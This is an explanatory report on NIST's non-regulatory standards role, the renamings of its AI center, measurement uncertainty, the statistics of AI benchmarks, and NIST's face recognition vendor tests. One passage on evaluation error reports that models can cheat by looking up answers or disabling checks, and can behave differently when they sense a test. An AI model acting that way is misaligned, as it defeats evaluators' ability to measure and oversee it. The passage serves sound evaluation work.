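# NIST's non-regulatory measurement and standards model as a template for AI institutes

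## What NIST is and what it cannot do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal laboratory in the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the national standards of measurement, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, tests technology and publishes technical guidance on subjects from encryption to fire safety. Manufacturers, software firms and other governments rely on this work, but with a couple of exceptions NIST cannot require anyone to use it. Since 2023 NIST has also housed the federal body that tests advanced AI models, which has been renamed twice and works with AI companies through voluntary agreements.

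### From the Bureau of Standards to NIST

Congress founded what is now NIST by an act of 3 March 1901. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which now contains NIST's statute, the act's first section was a single line renaming the Office of Standard Weights and Measures the National Bureau of Standards (NBS). The bureau began under the Treasury, and Congress moved it to the new Department of Commerce and Labor in 1903. When Labor became a separate department in 1913, it stayed with Commerce.

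NIST got its present name in August 1988, when Congress, worried about American manufacturing, passed the Technology Competitiveness Act as part of a larger trade law. The act kept the bureau's role as the lead national laboratory for measurements and calibrations, and aimed to strengthen its ability "to enhance the competitiveness of American industry". NIST therefore has a legal duty to help American companies as well as to measure what they make, which gives it a stake in their success.

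The U.S. Code formally gives nearly all of NIST's powers to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director of the Institute". The director runs five laboratories, for communications technology, engineering, information technology, materials and physical measurement. The current director, Arvind Raman, is the eighteenth and came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026). The Secretary is a cabinet member whom the President picks and can dismiss, so this arrangement gives NIST little independence from whichever administration is in office.

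### What "non-regulatory" means

A company that disagrees with a NIST document can ignore it. NIST lacks the enforcement powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also answers to the Secretary of Commerce. The bureau decides which sensitive goods, including advanced computer chips, companies need a license to export. It can refuse the license, and it can investigate and fine a company that exports without one. A company that disagrees with the bureau has to fight it or settle. In 2023 the bureau imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a hard drive maker, over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

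The statute describes NIST's thirteen functions in mild terms, such as assisting industry, advising government, cooperating with other bodies, coordinating, providing, and developing. NIST may "test, calibrate, and certify" measuring apparatus, but only for people who bring it in. Even in weights and measures, its oldest responsibility, NIST cooperates with the states to make their laws and inspection methods uniform, while state and local inspectors check the shop scales.

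The Secretary can make regulations for NIST. Under the U.S. Code, these can cover fees, the tolerances that standards submitted for verification must meet, the sealing of standards, the handling of money, and whatever else the Secretary thinks necessary to carry NIST's chapter into effect. That last item adds little power, because the Secretary can use it only to serve functions that Congress has already granted.

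In one field, Congress went further and expressly prohibited NIST from imposing requirements. A 2014 amendment directed NIST to work on voluntary practices for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In doing that work, the director "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" any specific solution or product, or that companies design or build their products in a particular way. Congress also barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that companies share with NIST for this purpose to regulate anyone, though existing duties to report under other laws still apply. The reasoning is that companies will tell a laboratory about their weak points more readily if regulators cannot use that information. But this protection covers only the work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, so by its terms it would not cover, for example, the results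 of a test of how much information an AI model can provide about chemical weapons.

NIST writes some binding rules, but they apply only to the federal government. It drafts Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which include the government's encryption standards. Once the Secretary of Commerce approves a standard as compulsory, federal agencies must follow it, except in national security systems. Private firms do not have to follow it unless a contract or another law requires them to.

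The other exception is NIST's power to investigate why a building failed. Since the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, its teams have been able to enter the site and subpoena evidence, but they cannot punish the owner or change the local building code.

### Measurements, guidelines, standards and regulations

People outside the field tend to use these four words loosely, which causes much of the confusion about NIST's power. Suppose NIST engineers build a wall in front of a furnace and find that it holds back the fire for 70 minutes, give or take three. That finding is a measurement, a statement about the world that includes its uncertainty. If the engineers then publish advice on building walls that last longer, they have written a guideline, which builders may follow or ignore.

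A standard is a specification that many parties have agreed to use, so that a wall tested in Ohio can be compared with one tested in Texas. In the United States, private bodies write most standards. For example, the nonprofit ASTM International publishes a furnace test for walls that American laboratories use. A standard becomes a regulation only when someone with legal authority requires it. If a city adopts a building code that requires walls between apartments to last an hour in the ASTM test, an inspector can stop construction that doesn't comply.

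When a city makes a furnace test mandatory, the text of the test doesn't change. ASTM International calls its standards "strictly voluntary" and adds that agencies often choose to use them in regulation or purchasing. It keeps a free online reading room for those incorporated into US regulations. A good deal of what NIST publishes is likewise voluntary as written but made mandatory by some regulations.

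"Standard" also has an older sense, which is a physical object or apparatus that fixes a unit, such as a reference mass. Congress used the word in this sense when it gave NIST custody of "the national standards of measurement". FIPS are called standards but are in effect regulations, though only for federal agencies.

### The push toward private standards

One reason NIST writes far fewer of the country's technical standards than it could in principle is the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996. Section 12(d) requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies", private organizations like ASTM whose members agree on the text of each standard. The definition of a technical standard is broad and covers performance specifications (the wall must last an hour), design specifications (the wall must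 have two layers of plasterboard), and related management practices.

Agencies set their own goals and are to use private standards "as a means to carry out policy objectives". Where a private standard would conflict with the law or prove "otherwise impractical", the head of the agency may use something else after sending an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. OMB summarizes these explanations for Congress each year. "Impractical" can be read broadly, and an agency needs only a letter to depart from the rule. Private standards are still the easy choice, because the head of the agency has to answer for the letter and Congress will hear about it.

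The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119*, revised in January 2016 for the first time since 1998, contains the detailed instructions. It covers both the use of standards and "conformity assessment", which means checking whether a product or process meets a standard. The American National Standards Institute, the private organization that coordinates standard-setting in the US, summarizes the act and the circular as telling agencies to "consider using" private standards in place of government ones whenever possible (ANSI, 2016). The statute uses the stronger phrase "shall use". In practice, the two readings are fairly similar because of the exception.

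Agencies must also consult the private bodies, and join their committees when that serves the public interest and the agency's mission and budget allow it. ASTM counted more than 1,400 people from federal agencies on its technical committees in 2016. The duty still has effect, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report* describes the department's work under both the act and the circular.

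The 1995 act gave NIST the new task of coordinating the standards work of federal, state and local government with that of the private sector. It also established the usual route by which NIST's science becomes binding. NIST measures something and brings the result to a private committee, whose members write a standard based on it. Then an agency with legal power adopts the standard, or a large customer writes it into a contract. NIST controls only the first step. At every later step, other people, many of them employees of the companies affected, can slow or change the work.

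### The Visiting Committee

Congress gave the bureau outside reviewers early on. Until 1988 the law provided for a visiting committee that came at least once a year and reported to the Secretary on the efficiency of the scientific work and the condition of the equipment. The 1988 act replaced it with the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which has the broader job of reviewing NIST's general policy, organization, budget and programs and making recommendations.

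The committee must have at least nine members, with a majority from US industry and none who are federal employees. By law, members are to be eminent in fields such as business, research, engineering, labor and education, and chosen solely on their records of distinguished service. They serve three-year terms and must take a year off after two full terms in a row. Congress has loosened the rules. Until 2007 the committee had to meet quarterly, and it now has to meet only twice a year. Until 2017 it had a fixed size of fifteen, with at least ten members from industry.

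The committee can protect NIST and the public only by giving advice and raising objections publicly, since it cannot overrule anyone. It advises "within the framework of applicable national policies" set by the President and Congress, and the director whose agency it reviews appoints its members and staff. But the U.S. Code requires it to write an annual report for the Secretary to pass on to Congress, due within 30 days of the President's budget request. It may also send reports on specific policy matters to the Secretary and Congress whenever it sees fit.

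### The AI center, 2023 to 2026

The AI center has a weaker legal basis than NIST itself. NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code has a section headed "Standards for artificial intelligence", but a 2025 printing lists no section for an AI institute or center. The executive branch set up the center on its own and has renamed it by announcement, whereas renaming NBS took an act of Congress.

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and lists fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security among the perils. The institute's stated mission was similarly broad, and included helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, working on ways to authenticate AI-generated content,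 and providing places where researchers could test for emerging risks. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for research and testing.

President Trump changed the policy within days of taking office in January 2025. His order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft press release that left the body with largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omitted the word "safety".

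The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promises that innovators will "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to limit innovators, so this makes more sense as a complaint about influence, since buyers and other agencies can come to expect what NIST only recommends.

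The statement gave CAISI six tasks and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It narrowed work on risk to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and dropped authentication of AI-generated content. CAISI was also to examine the AI systems of foreign adversaries for backdoors and malign influence, and to represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Both kinds of work were more prominent than they had been in 2023.

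The method was still voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of their models. MeriTalk reported that in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. By then it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. Two months later its director resigned and Raman became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

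The latest name came from a government-wide change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, up since 2017, *Super intelligence*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some other agencies still using "AI" in December.

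By late October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called recent. This time the mission hardly changed. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are those of June 2025 with "AI" changed to "SI". The only other notable change is that "NIST staff" twice replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the group the center works with.

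The center's publications also use the new term. According to NIST, CAISSI is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guideline called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" means the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. No developer has to follow the guideline.

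## How measurement becomes authority: reference values, traceability and uncertainty

NIST cannot require steel mills or hospitals to use its measurements. Many do anyway, because NIST provides enough information with each value for outsiders to check it, and because using the value is easier than arguing over measurements.

### Certified values

The simplest product of this kind is the reference material. In the bureau's early years, American foundries kept getting different results when they analyzed the same iron, and their trade association asked the bureau to supply samples of known composition. NIST now sells more than a thousand reference materials, including alloys, river sediment and peanut butter.

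To make a reference material, such as a steel, NIST prepares a large batch and checks that samples from different parts of it agree. It then measures the material, often by two methods that work on different principles and so are unlikely to share an error. Each sample comes with a certificate giving the value and its uncertainty, for example 8.05% nickel, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points. A laboratory that measures this steel with its own instrument and gets 8.30% knows that its result is about 0.25 percentage points too high.

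Customers can check the certificate, because many laboratories measure samples from the same batch with different instruments. If the certified value were wrong, their results would tend to differ from it in the same direction.

### A calibration chain in numbers

Most measurements trace back to NIST through intermediaries. Suppose a drug company checks its balance with a one-kilogram weight. A commercial laboratory calibrated that weight against a better one of its own, which NIST had calibrated against the national standard. Each comparison adds uncertainty, say 0.03 milligrams at NIST, 0.04 at the commercial laboratory and 0.12 on the company's balance.

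If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so adding them up would overstate the total. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.12²) = √0.0169 = 0.13 milligrams

Simple addition would have given 0.19. These figures are standard uncertainties, each equal to one standard deviation. Laboratories usually double the result to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, which here is plus or minus 0.26 milligrams.

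The company's balance contributes 85% of the sum of squares and NIST about 5%, so a better balance would reduce the uncertainty a lot, while better measurements at NIST would barely change it. The formula fails when the steps share a mistake. If everyone corrects for the buoyancy of air using the same wrong density, the errors don't cancel, and nobody could detect the mistake from the certificates.

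Metrologists call this unbroken chain, with the uncertainty stated at each step, traceability. Under NIST's policy, whoever reports a measurement has to support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses the measurement, not NIST, has to judge whether the support is good enough.

NIST also needs others to check its work. Until 2019, mass measurements were traced to a metal cylinder in a vault outside Paris, which was one kilogram by definition. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, and any laboratory with the right equipment can realize it. National laboratories therefore compare their results. They typically submit their figures before seeing anyone else's, then publish all of them by name. In the first comparison under the new definition, the results differed by more than the stated uncertainties could explain. The laboratories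 published those results too, and since 2021 they have used a consensus value for the kilogram while they work on the discrepancy. Publishing an embarrassing result like this makes their claims of agreement easier to believe.

### Why buyers and sellers both want one reference

Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 tonnes of steel scrap, priced by its nickel content. The dealer's laboratory finds 8.6% nickel and the buyer's finds 8.3%. If nickel costs $15,000 a tonne, the difference is worth $45,000, and each side has a reason to doubt the other's laboratory.

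Both laboratories now test the certified steel, which contains 8.05%. The dealer's laboratory measures 8.30%, which is 0.25 percentage points too high, and the buyer's measures 8.00%, which is 0.05 points too low. After correcting for these errors, both get 8.35% for the scrap. The dealer gives up most of the disputed money but can sell to the next customer without repeating the argument. That matters most to small, little-known dealers, and the only sellers who lose are those who profited from the confusion.

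This works because NIST has no stake in the shipment. Its legal duty to help American industry might make a foreign buyer suspicious, but the published comparisons with other countries' laboratories are a good answer to that suspicion.

### What an AI test measures

AI has a similar trust problem. A developer has an incentive to report its model's best score, and most customers can't check it. The steel analysts agreed on what nickel was, but someone who tests a model for "reasoning" has to show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures reasoning at all.

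*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the AI center by Keller, Steed and Bergman, distinguishes mathematical reasoning from accuracy at answering math problems. Developers often claim reasoning when their test measured only accuracy. A model might have memorized the problems, or it might reason well but lose points for formatting its answers badly. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended concept. It has external validity if its results hold outside the test, for example when a model that did well on exam questions has to help an engineer with a real design.

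The AI center's main guidance on the subject is a draft called AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer grades. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments for 60 days. The draft explains how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results. NIST says that such benchmarks are useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that they can't meet every objective.

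### The error in a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Doubling the standard error gives a range of about 64% to 76% around the model's 70% score. If a rival scores 75% on a different 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this error. Narrowing the range to plus or minus one point would take more than 8,000 questions. Keller and colleagues point out that some published results omit error bars.

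NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistical models, which separates "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy.

The variance in the formula, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, has two parts. One comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.15 and 0.06. With *k* runs of each question, the standard error is √(0.06/*k*/200) for benchmark accuracy and √((0.15 + 0.06/*k*)/200) for generalized accuracy.

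| Standard error, in percentage points | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Repeating the test soon gives a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on these 200 questions (benchmark accuracy), but it does little to reduce uncertainty about the model's accuracy on questions of this kind (generalized accuracy). The evaluator needs more questions for that. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

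AI 800-3 also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to calculate the chance of a correct answer. NIST tried it on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, with narrower ranges of uncertainty. The narrower ranges depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

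On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the models found the questions. Either people and models struggle with different things, or the writers' ratings were wrong. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But they were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, so the two scores mean different things to a company that needs the same right answer every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the related argument that accuracy isn't enough, drawing on Princeton researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents.

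### Errors that more questions don't remove

The standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions were selected. It assumes random selection, but benchmark authors tend to write questions that a computer can grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automation can push evaluators toward what is easy to score and away from what they wanted to know.

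Prompting is another source of error. A model may fail because the instructions didn't suit it, so evaluators try different wordings and settings. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they will overfit and the score will be too high. The network therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. This is sensible, but it makes the final score less precise. On a 200-question benchmark, it might leave 50 questions for the final test, which would double the standard error of a 70% score to 6.5 points. The network says very large sets need a smaller share for tuning.

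Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It inflates the score, and adding more questions from the same public source doesn't help. One remedy is to keep the test data hidden. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program, announced in July 2026, that does this. But outsiders can't inspect a hidden test as they can a jar of reference material. In March 2026 the AI center signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data without sharing it. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study how to run rigorous evaluations when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

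Models can also cheat by looking up the answers online or disabling the checks that would have caught a mistake, and they can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any sign of this in a model's written output, but a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognized it. Measuring unspoken awareness remains an open research problem.

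A metrologist would try to combine all of these with the sampling error. If prompting added 3 points of uncertainty and differences in how providers run the model added 2, the total for the 70% score would be √(3.2² + 3² + 2²), or 4.8 points. Evaluators seldom have good figures for these effects, however. Contamination has to be handled separately because it pushes scores only upward. The evaluator would have to subtract an estimate of its effect and then include the uncertainty of that estimate. The range of 64% to 76% is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in the score.

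### Tests built to order, and trials with people

Two other drafts from 2026 depart from the standard benchmark in different ways. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the first, AI 200-2, on 7 August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization follows a four-stage method to design its own assessment. AI systems go through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", and each Block is tied to a concept the organization wants to measure. For example, a hospital choosing software to write up patient visits might build events around missed drug allergies.

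ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". The hospital gets a test that resembles its own work, which should improve external validity. But a developer can't use a good result from that hospital at a bank with a different assessment, so the framework lacks much of what made the certified steel valuable to the scrap dealer. A shared method could still help the bank understand what the hospital did.

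The second is the draft guideline on uplift, SP 2400-801, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with AI to what they achieve under a status quo, usually in a randomized trial. According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), such studies increasingly inform decisions about safety and deployment.

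An uplift result has something close to a natural unit, such as the share of people who complete a task, but a precise estimate requires many participants. Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a laboratory procedure with only an internet search and 30% succeed, while 50 others also have an AI model and 50% succeed. The difference is 20 points, with a standard error of 9.6, so the plausible range is about 1 to 39 points. The model could hardly matter, or it could more than double the success rate. The baseline also changes, since ordinary internet search now includes AI, and a newer model may come out before the trial ends.

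In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose standardizing these trials with a framework from 2002, an approach much closer to how medicine tests a drug than to how NIST calibrates a weight. The framework covers four kinds of validity: construct validity, external validity, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether the AI rather than something else caused the difference. They add a fifth principle covering transparency, repeatability and verification.

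### Agreement between AI institutes

The nearest AI equivalent to the comparisons between national laboratories is the network behind the *Best Practice* document. The AI center founded this network in November 2024, and its ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated testing in February, after a meeting in San Diego. The longer July document refers readers to AI 800-2 at almost every step, so a non-binding American draft was shaping advice to evaluators abroad within six months.

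Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have so far agreed on good practice, which is easier than agreeing on results. In a real comparison, each institute would test the same model separately and submit its score without seeing the others, and the institutes would then publish the differences. The network recommends a simpler check for faulty setups, which can make a model perform worse than it should. Evaluators run their exploratory questions and see whether the results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. But the network's document suggests using only two to five exploratory questions, and even with five, the standard error of a 70% score is about 20 points. If the developer's score is the only one available, the reference value also comes from the company selling the model.

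### Whether capability can be calibrated

Skeptics can object that all this uses the language of metrology without its foundation. Capability has no unit, unlike mass, and no equivalent of the atoms that can be counted in nickel. NIST's own *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) questioned whether any single metric could measure all of AI. NIST's *Outline* for a proposed standard on AI testing put the specific methods in an appendix, partly because some of them were not mature.

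The usual reply is that NIST has often standardized a procedure before anyone had a settled theory. In the Rockwell hardness test, for example, a machine presses a diamond cone into steel with a set force, and the depth of the dent gives the hardness number. The procedure alone defines that number, with no more basic unit behind it, yet NIST sells steel blocks with certified hardness and manufacturers write the numbers into contracts. Furnace tests for walls also came decades before a good science of how fires spread. In computing, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces its work back to tests of fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then.

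This reply deals fairly well with the missing unit but less well with validity, because a procedure can give the same answer in every laboratory and still fail to predict what happens outside. NBS met this problem in the 1950s in a dispute over a battery additive. Engineers have had a century to learn what a hardness number implies for a gear or a drill bit. For AI, Keller and colleagues still list it as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's performance and risks afterwards. That prediction is much of what a government would want from such tests.

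The reply also doesn't supply a stable reference object. A steel hardness block keeps its value for years with proper care, whereas benchmarks stop being useful once the best models all score near the top. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it and how. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could partly replace the hardness block. Institutes could all run the same files with the same settings, and any large difference in their scores would point to a fault in someone's procedure. They can't do this with a closed model, because its developer can change or withdraw it at any time.

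## Testing companies' products in public: the face recognition evaluations

The makers of face recognition software guard their code about as closely as AI companies guard their models, but NIST can test the software because the makers send it working copies. Since 2017, NIST has run these copies on government photographs more or less continuously and published the scores under each company's name. It used to call the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) but has since split it in two, as NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) explains. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that checks who someone is, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other work on face images, such as estimating age.

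### How a company enters

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the steps for entering a video test that is free and open to developers worldwide. A developer first compiles its software, which turns readable code into a file that NIST can run but can't easily study. It fits the file to an interface that NIST publishes, then runs a validation program to confirm that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's. Finally, it encrypts the file and sends NIST a download link. In the main tests, a developer can submit a new version every four months.

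The rules in NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, last updated in 2021, make it hard for companies to hide a bad result. Companies can't enter anonymously, and they can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes whatever it finds. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and to use it only for the test. Companies may advertise their results if they add that NIST doesn't endorse them, but taking part doesn't give them special consideration for future contracts.

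The photographs in the largest study came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. NIST sequesters such data, hiding them from everyone whose software it tests. In one of its fingerprint tests, NIST gives participants similar public images for practice but no access to the test images "before, during, or after the test", because the Privacy Act protects them. A good test would need to keep the images hidden even without that law.

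### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below it.

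Suppose NIST gives an algorithm 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person and a million pairs of different people:

| Threshold | Same-person pairs below it | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs at or above it | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 70 | 50 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 80 | 150 | 1.5% | 10 | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 removes 99% of the false matches, but the software fails to recognize the right person 7.5 times as often. A bank might accept that, since a rejected customer can take another picture. A company could report a low rate for either error by choosing a convenient threshold and leaving out the other rate. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold so that all of them have the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates.

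Searching a database is much harder than checking one person's passport. If police search for a stranger among 1.6 million mugshots, the software makes up to 1.6 million comparisons. Even with the threshold at 80, it would match the stranger to about 16 innocent people. To keep the chance of any false match at 0.3%, the false match rate would have to be about 0.003/1,600,000, or one in 530 million. This arithmetic assumes a search is a series of independent one-to-one comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search algorithms work differently, so NIST has to test them separately.

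The false match rate also depends on how the test pairs different people. A study for the Department of Homeland Security found about a hundred times as many false matches when it paired people of the same age, sex and race as when it paired them at random. NIST now pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. A company testing its own product could pair people at random and report a far lower rate.

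### The 2019 study of demographic differences

An airport or a police force normally uses one match threshold for everyone, because the system can't adjust it to the person in the photo. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of elderly women than to pairs of young men, the women will get more false matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured how large such differences were. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and pictures taken at the border. Only the mugshots had a label for race, so for the rest the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

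False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration photos, false matches were most common among West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians.

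A number of algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matter, although the study didn't investigate causes. In mugshot searches, many algorithms produced more false alarms for African American women. But a few developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied search algorithms whose false alarm rates did not detectably differ between groups, and NIST said the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

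False non-matches depended more on how the photos were taken. Black people had the lowest rates on the mugshots, which are taken under standard conditions, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others on the lower-quality border photos.

Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Instead, they published more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually one for each algorithm. This was right for buyers, who use one algorithm at a time, but it let everyone else quote the part they liked. The Los Angeles Times (2019) predicted that the report wouldn't settle the argument between critics and defenders of the technology. The following month, *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, pointed to 17 leading algorithms whose false non-match rates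 were at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. That is a fair point about the best products, but NIST had found larger differences in false matches, the errors that can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

The study also showed how much companies respond to the measure used to rank them. NIST had been sending developers demographic results since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences. Some may have done so, but Grother and colleagues wrote that a prime incentive for developers in these tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. NIST therefore planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers toward equal false match rates.

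### Accuracy and demographic gaps in 2025 and 2026

NIST found that face recognition software became 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, errors on a test with good frontal photos fell by another factor of three between 2020 and 2025. In January 2025, the best system missed 0.13% of true matches, with a false match rate of 0.003%. At the end of March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed about one match in 500 when its threshold was set to allow one false match in a million.

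The demographic gaps haven't closed in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2025 the top algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65, 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Among the ten best algorithms, the rate averaged about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Some companies have narrowed their gaps since 2018, while other companies' gaps have widened.

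Ratios this large may be unreliable because few people fall into a group as narrow as West African women over 65, which makes the estimate noisy, and because cameras and labeling mistakes can differ between countries. Brendan Klare of the American vendor Rank One, now called ROC, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups.

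Faulty labels can't explain all the differences between demographic groups, because they would affect every algorithm. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, one search algorithm had about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm searching the same photos, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which creates more chances for error. If false alarms rise in proportion, a difference of about 60 times remains.

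### Why companies enter without having to

By about 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. They did so in large part because governments buy face recognition for passports, borders and policing, and NIST tests it on photos from those settings. A purchasing officer who can't judge the technology can look up its score. Some buyers also require the test. Under a 2022 Virginia law, police can use only face recognition software that NIST has evaluated, with at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset, which made the voluntary test compulsory for anyone who wanted to sell them such software.

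Companies also use the results as advertising. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved "top performance" in the search test. NIST publishes so many categories that quite a few companies can claim a win. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the number one Western vendor for verification at borders, and third in the world. A newcomer can get publicity without winning a category. Iris ID placed slightly above the middle when it first entered the one-to-one test in March 2026, and Biometric Update still named it in the headline of *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

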